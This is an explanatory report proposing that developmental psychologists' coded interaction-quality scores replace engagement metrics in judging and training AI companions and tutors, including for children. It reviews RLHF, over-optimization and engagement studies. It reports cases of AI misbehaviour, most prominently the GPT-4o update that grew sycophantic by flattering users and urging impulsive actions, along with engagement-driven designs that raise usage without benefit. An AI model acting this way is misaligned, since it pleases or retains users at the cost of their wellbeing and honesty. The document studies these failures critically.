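# Coded measures of interaction quality as alternatives to engagement metrics in AI objectives

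## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Developmental psychologists have long measured how an adult and a child interact by recording the two together and having trained observers score the recording against a written manual. Companies that build conversational AI tend to look at engagement metrics, which are measures of how much people use a system, such as time spent, conversation length and return visits. The proposal is to replace these metrics with scores like the psychologists'. Developers would use the scores to judge chatbots, tutors and talking toys, and perhaps also to train them. The idea fits products for children most directly, since psychologists wrote the manuals with children in mind, but much of the reasoning also applies to systems that talk with adults.

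Suppose a five-year-old talks with an AI-enabled stuffed toy for twenty minutes, and its developer wants to know whether the session went well. The usage log shows the session's length, the number of turns and that the child started another session before dinner. By those measures the session was a success, but the log could look much the same if the child had spent the twenty minutes struggling to make himself understood instead of absorbed in storytelling. A trained observer with the recording might disagree with the log-based verdict after checking whether the toy's replies took up what the child had just said, whether it helped him when he got stuck or simply supplied the answer, and how much room it left him to talk.

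Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe a real case of this sort. One of them watched two children, aged five and six, with a toy they had named Gremmy. The children tucked it into a doll's bed and came back to it throughout the day, and days later one of them mentioned something it had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger. The child began searching the house, and the toy never suggested asking a parent. That day would look excellent on a usage log, and finding a charger quickly would have made it look better still. An observer would probably have marked the episode as a fault. Because this is one family's experience and nobody came to harm, it doesn't show which record is the better guide to what is good for a child.

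### What observers do

A coding system is a manual that trained observers use to turn recorded behaviour into numbers, called coded scores. Some manuals ask for a single rating of a whole episode, on a scale that describes each level. Others have the observer label and count individual behaviours, turn by turn. Kalil, Lu and Sarrazin (2026), in *The Promise of LLMs for Measuring Parent–Child Interaction*, give responsiveness, the complexity of the language and talk about things beyond the here and now as typical dimensions to score. Many of these are based on what Harvard's Center on the Developing Child calls "serve and return", in which the child does or says something, the adult responds fittingly, and the child can build on the response. Coding has taught researchers a good deal about how parents' talk shapes children's language and thinking, but Kalil and colleagues call it costly and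 slow, and observers can attend to only so many dimensions at once.

### How a language model learns from a reward

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and the newer talking toys, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers train the model on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. People then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number.

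The usual rule for fitting the reward model treats the gap d between two replies' scores as the strength of a preference, and predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Manning's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a textbook chapter, traces it to a 2017 paper in which Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using only about a thousand human comparisons.

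The mathematics is the same whether the reward is a count of minutes or a coded score. This makes the proposal easy to state in technical terms, but it also means that nothing in the training procedure itself would reveal a bad choice of reward.

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing two uses of a score. An evaluation signal is a score that developers use to judge or compare AI systems without training them on it. If the toy company has two versions of its product, pays observers to score fifty sessions with each and ships the one that scores higher, the coded score is an evaluation signal. A reward signal is a score that a system is trained to increase. If the company uses software to apply the same manual to every reply during training, and adjusts the model to score higher, the coded score is a reward signal.

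The same number may be used as an evaluation score and as a reward. Manning's chapter describes evaluation scores as "structurally the same kind of signal" that reinforcement learning uses, but treats whether they work as rewards as a separate question. They may not, because a reward changes the system being scored, in whatever direction raises the score. Lambert therefore separates the training score from evaluations that developers hold back, and calls it over-optimization when the training score keeps improving while the held-back results get worse.

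Lambert also calls the reward a "proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome wanted. The toy company wants, or ought to want, the child to be better off in a year, but training cannot wait a year to score each reply. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, explains that the outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe, so training falls back on "dense" proxies, such as engagement, which supply a value at every turn. A coded score is also a proxy, so the proposal needs evidence that this score tracks the goal more closely than engagement does and continues to do so when a model is trained to maximize it.

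### The six premises

Laid out as an argument, the proposal depends on six claims.

1. Engagement is a poor target. A system can raise it without doing its users any good.
2. Observers can score interaction quality reliably, so that the score depends on the interaction and hardly at all on who did the scoring.
3. The scores predict outcomes that matter, such as a child's later language.
4. The scores keep their meaning when the child's partner is an AI system.
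5. Software can do the scoring, and come close enough to what trained observers would have given.
6. The scores survive optimization. They still track quality after training has pushed a system to raise them.

The claim about engagement motivates the proposal. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of a home robot for autistic children, warns, for instance, that researchers who treat engagement or enjoyment as a proxy for therapeutic value will easily overestimate the developmental effect. But coded scores could be useful or worthless regardless of how good a measure engagement is.

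A developer who wants to use coded scores for evaluation needs them to be reliable, to predict some outcome, and to mean the same thing with an AI partner as with a human one. Whether to automate the scoring then depends on budget. A company comparing two versions of a toy can pay people to score a few hundred recordings, and many academic studies have used fewer. Using the scores as a reward in training requires automation, because training needs scores for many thousands of replies and no team of observers can keep up with that.

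Coded scores need to remain valid under full optimization only when they are used as rewards. The distinction between evaluation and reward is not perfectly sharp, since a developer who tries forty versions and ships the one that scores best is also optimizing, only more slowly. Still, one can accept coded scores as evaluations and reject them as rewards.

The claim about AI partners needs its own evidence. Shah and Murphy-Reuter point out that responsiveness may not be all that makes human relationships good for children. They cite Dana Suskind's argument that friction matters too, because a child has to cope with another person's needs and learns that people can fall out and make up. A toy has no needs of its own, so it might score very highly for responsiveness and still lack something that accompanied responsiveness in every human pair researchers have scored. There is little evidence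 on this. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and by Shah and Murphy-Reuter's account only about 5 per cent explored relationship formation and attachment.

### Who has tried it

As of December 2026, no one has published an attempt to train an AI system using an established developmental coding manual and then measure the system's effects on children. Several groups have done parts of this.

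Chun, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length*, come closest to stating the idea for children. They had a large language model read transcripts of children talking with adults and score the children's turns from 1 to 10 on two scales. Expansion measures how much the child elaborates and reasons, and Independence measures how much the child moves the conversation on without relying on the adult. Three experts scored 300 of the turns and agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 for Expansion and 0.76 for Independence). The model's scores differed from theirs by about one point on average. Chun and colleagues suggest that the scores could help evaluate tutoring systems and could serve as "dense, turn-level reward signals", so that a tutor would learn to ask questions that draw children out, but they did not train such a tutor.

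Their own figures suggest one way it could go wrong. When a child's turn was one standard deviation longer than usual for that child, the odds of a higher Expansion score rose about tenfold, and with length held constant, Expansion no longer rose with age. A tutor rewarded for Expansion might well learn to keep children talking at length, so the objective would again reward conversation length, though indirectly. Length would not be all it rewarded, however, because among turns of similar length, those with causal connectives had about twelve times the odds of a higher score.

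Anderson and colleagues make the most general version of the proposal, for adults who consult chatbots about their relationships and hard decisions. They want providers to offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Among the training signals they consider, the easiest to collect are markers that a judge can score on a single turn, such as whether the reply invites the user to take another person's perspective or keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. This is event coding, though they don't call it that, and it draws on the psychology of well-being rather than on developmental manuals. They accept that someone would first have to validate the markers against real outcomes. They would also use follow-up surveys, days or weeks after a conversation, for evaluation first and for training only "where validated".

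Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DinoCompanion*, did train a system for a dinosaur-shaped children's robot that takes in video and speech. They collected recordings of 128 caregiver–child pairs, and annotators gave each clip a preference score from 1 to 7 and a risk score from 0 to 4. They then trained the model to raise preference minus a multiple of risk, with a larger multiple where the model was less certain. This is close to the proposal, but the annotators used the project's own labels rather than an established coding manual. Wang and colleagues also describe the objective as one that "maximizes engagement" under a risk penalty, and they call for "strong stickiness" in their design diagram. They report no outcomes for children, only results on their own benchmark of ten skills related to attachment, the child's bond with a caregiver. The robot's model averaged 57.15 per cent,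 against 72.3 for human experts. Without the risk penalty, the average rose to 60.42 but the model's ability to detect risk collapsed, so a developer who chose between versions by the average alone would have picked the one without the penalty.

The most complete test of an observers' manual as a training signal comes from adult counselling. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as giving up drinking. Its manual for scoring counsellors is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) derived two scales from this code, one rating whether a reply keeps the client's goal in view and the other whether it respects the client's position. A language model scored candidate replies on both scales, and the scores determined which replies the counsellor model should learn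 to prefer and which to avoid. The training method was direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. A judge from a different model family evaluated the results, so that the trained counsellor could not benefit from the first judge's quirks.

Training against confrontational replies made the counsellor worse at keeping to the goal on all three models tested, and it improved respect for the client's position on only two. Instructing the model in its prompt improved that respect without making it worse at keeping to the goal, so Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the optimization. They tested single replies to transcribed sessions, with no live clients, so it is unclear how much the decline would matter in practice.

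Other work uses the same components for different purposes. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) trains reward models on automatically labelled caregiver behaviour, such as requests for clarification, but the language model takes the child's place and the aim is to teach it grammar. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* presents a benchmark for children's AI companions because its makers found no widely used multilingual one that "scores positive interaction quality rather than only whether a model refuses harm". Even where a good manual exists, developers and researchers often don't use it. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which only 6 of 15 studies of AI counsellors checked whether the system was doing motivational interviewing properly, and notes that studies that do check tend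 to prefer expert ratings to the manual.

No study has yet followed a child whose AI companion was trained on coded scores, so the case for the proposal rests on research into other problems. The evidence on how reliable such scores are and what they predict comes mostly from studies of human caregivers, and the fullest training experiment comes from counselling for adults.

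## Engagement: what it measures and where it fails as an objective

Some engagement metrics cover a single session and others a longer period, and a product can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines two of the most common for Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Retention is the share of users who are active on a given day, usually the thirtieth, after their first conversation.

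Engagement is easily confused with approval, satisfaction and benefit. Approval is a user's immediate judgement of a single reply, given as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Satisfaction is the user's judgement of the whole product after some use. Benefit is whether using the product improves the person's life, and users can be wrong about that.

All of these often move together, which is why developers substitute one for another, but any two can diverge. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a lab result, understands the answer and closes the app is satisfied and has benefited, with almost no engagement. Approval and engagement diverged in Chai's own data. When Irvine and colleagues picked replies by their predicted chance of a four-star rating, the highest available, conversations grew by 1.24 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.47. One reason was that users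 had given four stars to 84.3 per cent of the messages they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate how approval can differ from benefit by imagining a user who keeps asking what a romantic interest's silence means and is told each time that the person is probably just busy. Each reply might earn a thumbs-up, but over several weeks the replies delay an honest look at the situation. Approval can also differ from satisfaction, since flattery that pleases in one answer may annoy the user by the fortieth. And people can be dissatisfied with a change that is good for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how some users experienced OpenAI's GPT-5, a model that experts judged safer than its predecessor, as the loss of a friend.

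### Rewarding engagement directly

The Chai study is dated, since its chatbot ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. It is still useful because Irvine and colleagues rewarded two kinds of user behaviour separately and published the effect of each.

The team began with pseudo-labels, which are labels that software derives from users' behaviour without asking anyone for an opinion. One kind marked a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. When that number was one, every reply in a conversation except the last counted as engaging. The other kind marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to ask for a different one. The team had 50 million partial conversations to draw on. They trained a reward model to predict the label from the recent conversation. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message and sent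 only the one that the reward model scored highest.

Selecting among drafted replies is milder than reinforcement learning because it doesn't change the chatbot. Even so, drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 per cent.

To compare the labels, Irvine and colleagues followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. One group used the chatbot without a reward model. The gains over that baseline were as follows.

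| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The retention gap between the top two rows is well outside the margins of error, about 4.5 points each. A developer who looked only at conversation length would have rejected the second reward model, though it brought back far more users. So "engagement" is too vague a name for an objective, even before considering whether users benefit. The study's best-known figures, conversations up to 70 per cent longer and retention up by more than 30 per cent in tests on groups of 10,000 new users, come from different trials. In the trial that produced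 the retention figure, conversations grew by 16.8 per cent.

Irvine and colleagues wanted to build an entertaining chatbot and judged how entertaining it was by how much people used it. They didn't measure anything about users' lives outside the app, so their results don't show whether the people who kept using it were better or worse off as a result.

### The GPT-4o update

Two years later OpenAI ran into trouble with user approval. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that had become noticeably more sycophantic, aiming to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

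OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more simply that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

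The checks before release didn't stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the version based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

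OpenAI trained the update partly on what users liked, then tested it largely by asking whether users liked it. Such a test is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to be liked. The testers who had doubts worked more like trained observers, judging the replies themselves instead of users' reactions to them. But they relied on general impressions, with no manual or score, and were easy to overrule.

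OpenAI's account is mainly about approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose *New York Times* report drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, add that engagement was misleading too. By that April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and four employees said that test users were more likely to come back each day to the version it later released. The March version that engineers rolled back to was also sycophantic, according to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. A list of cases can't show how common such crises are or how many the chatbot caused. But some people in that period were returning every day for hours, and judged by usage alone they would have been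 among the product's most successful users.

Choosing between versions is a slow form of optimization, so a developer can end up optimizing for return visits without training on them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is either 1 or 0. The model changes after an attempt that earns a 1 and stays the same after a 0. A company that tests each update on a sample of users and releases it only if retention holds up or improves is following much the same rule, whatever the update was for. OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but the April episode suggests that one choice among a few candidates can do a good deal of damage.

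### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. OpenAI says it cares more whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as a sign that the product is useful. The statement does not say whether return visits affect training or only decisions about what to release.

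The company repeated part of this in January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertisements for users on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The pledge matters more when a company sells advertisements, because it then has a direct reason to want people looking at the screen. By May the company was preparing to extend the trial to five more countries, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

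These statements rule out optimizing for time spent, but not for other engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That is still an engagement target, and the sycophantic update had done well on this sort of measure.

### Whether people who use AI more are better off

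For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who used Character.AI, a platform for talking with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how far chatting had become part of daily life (which they call interaction intensity), how much people used the characters for companionship and how much they confided in them. They also asked about well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

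People who had used the characters more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them (an odds ratio of 1.95), so they would have counted as successes under a retention metric. At follow-up, use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time spent with other people in person, and less time in person was associated with lower well-being. Combining the two associations gives a tiny difference in well-being, about 0.02 of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between engagement at the start and well-being a year later.

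The causal explanation is also open to doubt. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so the figures fit equally well with unhappy people seeing less of others and turning to chatbots as a result. Nearly 63 per cent of the original group didn't return, and heavier users were among those less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it cannot recover what the missing people would have said. The study still casts doubt on the assumption that people who stay with a companion app for a year must be gaining from it.

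Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested causation in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Most of them (84.4 per cent) had mainly used AI for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. The effects are modest, participants knew which group they were in, and loneliness is only one part of benefit, since somebody may be a little lonelier but much better at their job.

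The closest evidence for children is the trial in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*. It involved 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a talking desktop robot, at home. Half the families kept the robot and half put it out of reach for eight weeks. Of the 19 children with usable results who kept it, 16 used it daily or almost daily, according to their guardians, and the children rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use.

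The children who lost the robot nonetheless did better socially. Their average score for social motivation, as rated by guardians, rose from 32.8 to 41.2, while the average for children who kept the robot fell from 35.1 to 30.2. On a test of reading emotions from pictures of eyes, scored out of 28, the children without the robot improved from 13.8 to 16.6, while the other group's scores barely changed. One guardian in the group that kept the robot described a boy who answered its questions about emotions correctly but then seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

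Guardians knew which group their child was in, which may have biased their ratings. This is less of a concern for the eye test, which the children took themselves and researchers scored. A harder problem is that 11 of the 18 guardians in the withdrawal group reported doing more with their children once the robot had gone. The improvement may have come from reading and playing outdoors with a parent, in which case the robot did harm only by taking up time. The trial was also small, and the researchers did not record how long each child used the robot. The groups differed at the outset in time since diagnosis, though adjusting for this did not change the main results.

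The robot also did some good. Guardians' ratings of the children's anxiety fell from 37.8 to 32.6 among those who kept the robot and stayed at about 40 among those who didn't. This is a real gain for an autistic child, and a developer could reasonably argue that it is why the children kept using the robot. Heavy use may have tracked comfort fairly well but not social development, and the robot's makers could not have discovered this from a usage log.

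This evidence doesn't show that heavy use is harmful in general. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 users of the company's own chatbot, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. The finding is correlational and comes from a company studying its own product, but it fits the rest of the evidence. There is good evidence that a system can raise engagement without benefiting its users, but not that raising engagement usually harms them.

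### What can be said for engagement

Return visits partly reflect usefulness. People stop opening an app that gives bad answers, and in the Chai trial, selecting replies that users were less likely to reject improved retention more than selecting replies that kept them talking. Children can't learn from a tutor they never open, and even *Engagement Is Not Transfer* accepts engagement as a prerequisite for any intervention with children.

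Engagement is also very convenient to measure. It can be collected from every conversation, in every language, at almost no cost. The 50 million examples in the Chai data needed no annotators, and the results kept improving as the team used more of them. Two analysts with the same log and the same definition will get the same count of return visits, which makes that count hard to dispute. OpenAI's testers had nothing comparable to offer in April 2025. A coded score is at a disadvantage because it depends on people's judgement.

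Even when people agree on the count, it can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the conversation. When Irvine and colleagues deliberately delayed replies, conversations became 3 per cent shorter with a one-second delay and 6 per cent shorter with a two-second delay.

Another argument for using engagement as an objective is that it respects people's choices. If adults keep returning to a chatbot, a developer who decides they would be better off with something else could be accused of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues take this seriously, which is why their well-being mode is opt-in. The argument is weaker for a five-year-old, whose parents wouldn't normally decide based on the child's enthusiasm alone.

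### Rewarding what happens later

If benefit is the goal, the obvious alternative is to reward it directly. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-ups that would cover outcomes such as whether users regret a decision less or have made progress towards a goal they set themselves. Established questionnaires on life satisfaction and flourishing could help in evaluation. Rewarding such outcomes would, at least in principle, remove the need for coded scores, which are a proxy available sooner.

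Delayed outcomes are hard to train on. Suppose a user has thirty conversations with a chatbot over a month about whether to leave a job, and afterwards reports how much they regret the decision. Training must then divide that one rating among several hundred replies, although much of what shaped it happened away from the chatbot. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse with longer delays because the feedback becomes sparser and noisier.

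Anderson and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the problem. The more demanding one is to compare whole courses of conversation and train the model towards those that ended in less regret. This avoids dividing up the credit but requires follow-up data on a great many users. The less demanding one is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If the prediction after turn t is V(t), the training can reward a reply by the change it brings about, V(t+1) − V(t). Potential-based shaping adds such differences to the final reward so that they cancel out over the whole conversation, apart from a constant that the model cannot affect. The model gets feedback at every turn, and the behaviour that scores best overall stays the same. Anderson and colleagues point out that this helps with assigning credit but does not settle which outcome to aim for.

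Delay is a practical problem too. At five major updates a year, OpenAI would often have replaced a model before a three-month measure of it arrived. Irvine and colleagues found even thirty-day retention challenging and expensive to measure because of the delay, and they normally tested it only for reward models that had first lengthened conversations. The follow-ups would also have to ask people about private matters, and those who answer may not be typical of those who don't. Anderson and colleagues accept that privacy and noise are problems, but reply that developers already shape long-term outcomes by optimizing for engagement, without checking what those outcomes are.

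These difficulties are worse with young children. A five-year-old cannot usefully report regret, and in the Qrobot trial 28 of the 40 children needed a researcher to read the anxiety questions aloud. The outcomes that parents and teachers care about, such as language, may take years to show. A developer who wants to act sooner needs something observable in the interaction that earlier research has tied to those outcomes. Developmental psychologists built their coding systems for roughly this purpose, though for children's interactions with adults, not machines.

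## Interaction quality: what developmental coding systems score

Many of these coding systems descend from one that the psychologist Mary Ainsworth wrote in the 1960s for a study of mothers and babies in Baltimore. She wanted to know what in a mother's everyday care leads a baby to rely on her for comfort and explore confidently when she is near. Her main answer was sensitivity, which *Maternal Sensitivity Scales* (1969) divides into four steps: noticing the baby's signals, interpreting them correctly, responding promptly and responding appropriately. Researchers now study fathers and other carers too, so they often call it caregiver sensitivity.

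Care can go wrong in how a mother notices, interprets or responds to her baby's signals. Some mothers notice slight restlessness, while others notice only loud crying. A mother who wants some peace may read her baby's bids for attention as tiredness and put him to bed, while a very alert one may mistake every movement of his mouth for hunger. If a response comes too late, the baby can't connect it with what he did, so he doesn't learn that he can affect the people around him. A prompt response can still be the wrong one, as when a mother tries to play with a hungry baby. Ainsworth judges whether a response fits partly by whether the exchange reaches a satisfying end. For example, a baby whose mother has held him for long enough doesn't reach for her again as soon as she puts him down.

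Ainsworth thinks that from about the end of the first year, the best response is often a compromise between what the child wants and what will make him feel secure and competent in the long run. She calls this "a tricky judgment", because adults do so much "for the baby's own good" that mainly suits themselves. Such compromises mean that a sensitive adult will sometimes displease a child, so sensitivity is different in principle from approval, the signal that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

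### Ainsworth's four scales

Sensitivity is one of four scales, each running from 1 to 9. Ainsworth describes what a mother at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is like, and the rater looks for the closest match. The descriptions at the two ends come to roughly this:

| Scale | A mother who scores 9 | A mother who scores 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Reads even subtle signals correctly and responds promptly and fittingly | Acts almost entirely on her own wishes and moods |
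| Cooperation or interference | Waits for a natural break in what the baby is doing, or coaxes him | Breaks in arbitrarily, by force or by constant instruction |
| Availability or ignoring | Stays aware of the baby while doing other things, and acknowledges him | Mostly doesn't notice him |
| Acceptance or rejection | Respects his will even when he is angry, and soon gets over any irritation | Often resents him more than she enjoys him |

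The descriptions of intermediate scores are just as specific. A mother who scores 5 for sensitivity is sensitive more often than not but has striking lapses. One who scores 3 for cooperation interferes a lot, though usually for a reason the observer can see.

Availability covers only whether the mother acknowledges the baby, so a mother who responds constantly but badly can score high on it. A mother scores low for cooperation if she interferes with the baby by physical force, or if she is "at" him most of the time, teaching him tricks and getting him to perform them whatever his mood.

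These distinctions can be hard to find in the data. *Variation in the mu-opioid receptor gene (OPRM1)*, a study of genes and children's attachment, reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between the four scales, so high that the researchers averaged them into one score. Perhaps mothers who do well on one scale nearly always do well on the others, or perhaps raters form one general impression and base all four scores on it. Even if mothers' strengths do occur together, an AI system's might not.

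### From recording to score

*Mary Ainsworth's legacy* (Mesman and Emmen, 2013), a review of instruments for observing sensitivity, reports that Ainsworth rated mothers from written accounts of home visits, including five four-hour visits in the last quarter of the baby's first year. Researchers now usually watch for only 10 to 30 minutes. A note published with Ainsworth's scales warns that 10 to 15 minutes is "most unlikely to be enough" to estimate well how a mother and baby typically behave.

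Researchers set tasks so they can observe more in less time. In *A psychometric evaluation of the NICHD Parent-Infant Interaction Scales* (2026), parents were filmed at home playing without toys, sharing a book and changing the baby's clothes, for two to three minutes each. The researchers included the clothing change because it was likely to upset the baby slightly, and they wanted to see how the parent responded. With older children, researchers often set a puzzle that is too hard for the child to finish alone. *Mothers’ and Fathers’ Personality, Infants’ Anger Proneness, and Responsive Parenting* describes a longer session of 35 minutes in five situations, including one in which the parent was busy in the kitchen. Coders rated each situation separately, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

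Coders need a lot of practice. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight raters prepared to score videos of Hong Kong kindergartens. A certified trainer taught them for two days. They then each scored the same five videos independently, discussed the differences with the trainer and repeated the exercise with five more. Two randomly chosen raters scored each of the remaining 77 recordings, and the team averaged their scores. In *Mothers With Postpartum Psychiatric Disorders* (Heinisch, Galeris and colleagues, 2019), the five psychology students who did the coding practised every week for six months.

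Coders should also work blind, without knowing anything about the people on screen that might sway them. Heinisch and colleagues' coders didn't know which mothers had a diagnosis. Small teams can't always manage this. *Improving Parent–Child Relationships for Young Parents in the Shadow of Complex Trauma* (Kemmis-Riggs, Dickes and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a parenting programme in which one of the three coders had also delivered the programme as a therapist.

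Because coding is slow, many teams have a second person score only a sample of the recordings to check that the coders agree. In *Emotional Availability in Samples of Mothers at High Risk for Depression* (2019), Frigerio, Porreca and colleagues did this for 24 of 68 mothers.

The scores are better suited to comparing groups than to judging one family. Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *Practitioner Review*, a paper by 47 attachment researchers and clinicians, point out that measures of attachment and of parenting related to it produce too many false alarms and misses even for screening. A company can fairly safely use the scores to compare fifty sessions with one toy against fifty with another, but a single session's score is a less reliable basis for judging that session.

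### Global rating and event coding

Each of Ainsworth's scales gives a whole episode one global rating, whereas event coding counts single behaviours. *Longitudinal Influences of DRD4 Polymorphism and Early Maternal Caregiving on Personality Development* turns Ainsworth's steps into counts. The researchers first defined a signal as any sound the baby made, any unhappy expression, or anything he directed at his mother, such as looking at her for at least three seconds or grabbing at the questionnaire she was filling in. They then measured the share of signals she reacted to at all, how often she reacted within three seconds, and how often her response suited what he seemed to want.

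A global rating doesn't show how an interaction went wrong. Heinisch and colleagues give the example of a depressed mother who responds appropriately but late and a psychotic mother who responds at once but inappropriately. Both would score low on sensitivity, though they need different help. A global rating also doesn't record the order of events. *Parental and Infant Gender Factors in Parent–Infant Interaction* argues that order matters particularly to babies, because they learn what to expect of people from how one event follows another, well before they can use symbols.

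Event coding can miss what a behaviour means. The first of the counts above scores a glance at a crying baby the same as picking him up. A count can also overrate a mother whose baby has given up signalling. Ainsworth observed that some babies make few demands, perhaps because they are used to getting no answer, and she told raters not to give a mother a higher score for availability just because she had few signals to ignore. The share of signals answered does not include this correction, so a mother whose baby signals only twice a day gets a perfect score if she answers both times.

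Even the most detailed coding requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which responses were fitting. Splitting a score into parts also doesn't always produce separate information. Heinisch and colleagues rated responsiveness and promptness on separate scales to distinguish mothers with different problems, but the two scales correlated at 0.93 among healthy mothers and 0.96 among those in treatment.

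The Maternal Behavior Q-Sort, one of the instruments that Mesman and Emmen reviewed, combines specific behaviours with an overall judgement. After a long home visit, the observer sorts 90 cards with statements such as "interventions satisfy baby" into nine piles of ten, from least to most typical of the mother. Experts have already sorted the same cards to describe an ideally sensitive mother. The mother's score is the correlation between the two sorts, which can range from −1 (the exact opposite of the ideal) to 1 (a perfect match).

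A developer might use global ratings to compare two systems and event codes to train one. A global rating gives one number for a whole conversation, which is enough for a comparison but does little to show which replies account for it. Event codes apply to single turns, which makes them better suited to training but also more likely to miss context.

### Four instruments

Mesman and Emmen searched about a thousand papers and found 50 instruments for measuring parental sensitivity. They found that the eight most widely used all kept the core of Ainsworth's definition, but seven also treated an adult's smiles, affection or cheerful tone as part of sensitivity, which Ainsworth's scale does not. Two studies that both report "sensitivity" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

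Of these coding systems, the Emotional AvailabilityScales emphasize emotion the most. Their author, Zeynep Biringen, calls affect "the key characteristic of the sensitivity construct". Four of the six scales score the adult, for sensitivity, structuring (guiding the child's play and setting limits), non-intrusiveness and non-hostility. The other two score how the child responds to the adult and involves the adult in play. Each scale runs from 1 to 7. Frigerio and colleagues explain that 5.5 or more indicates a healthy relationship, about 4 an inconsistent one, and 3 or less a problem. Coders can also score each scale by adding up seven subscales, two scored out of 7 and five out of 3, for a maximum of 29.

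The system also summarizes the relationship on a 100-point scale, on which 61 to 80 is the "complicated" zone. Adults in this zone are emotionally warm but inconsistently sensitive, often in a relationship marked by dependency. Thirteen of the 18 mothers with a substance use disorder in Frigerio and colleagues' study fell into it. The category is useful for thinking about companion chatbots, since an instrument that recorded only warmth would miss inconsistent sensitivity and dependency.

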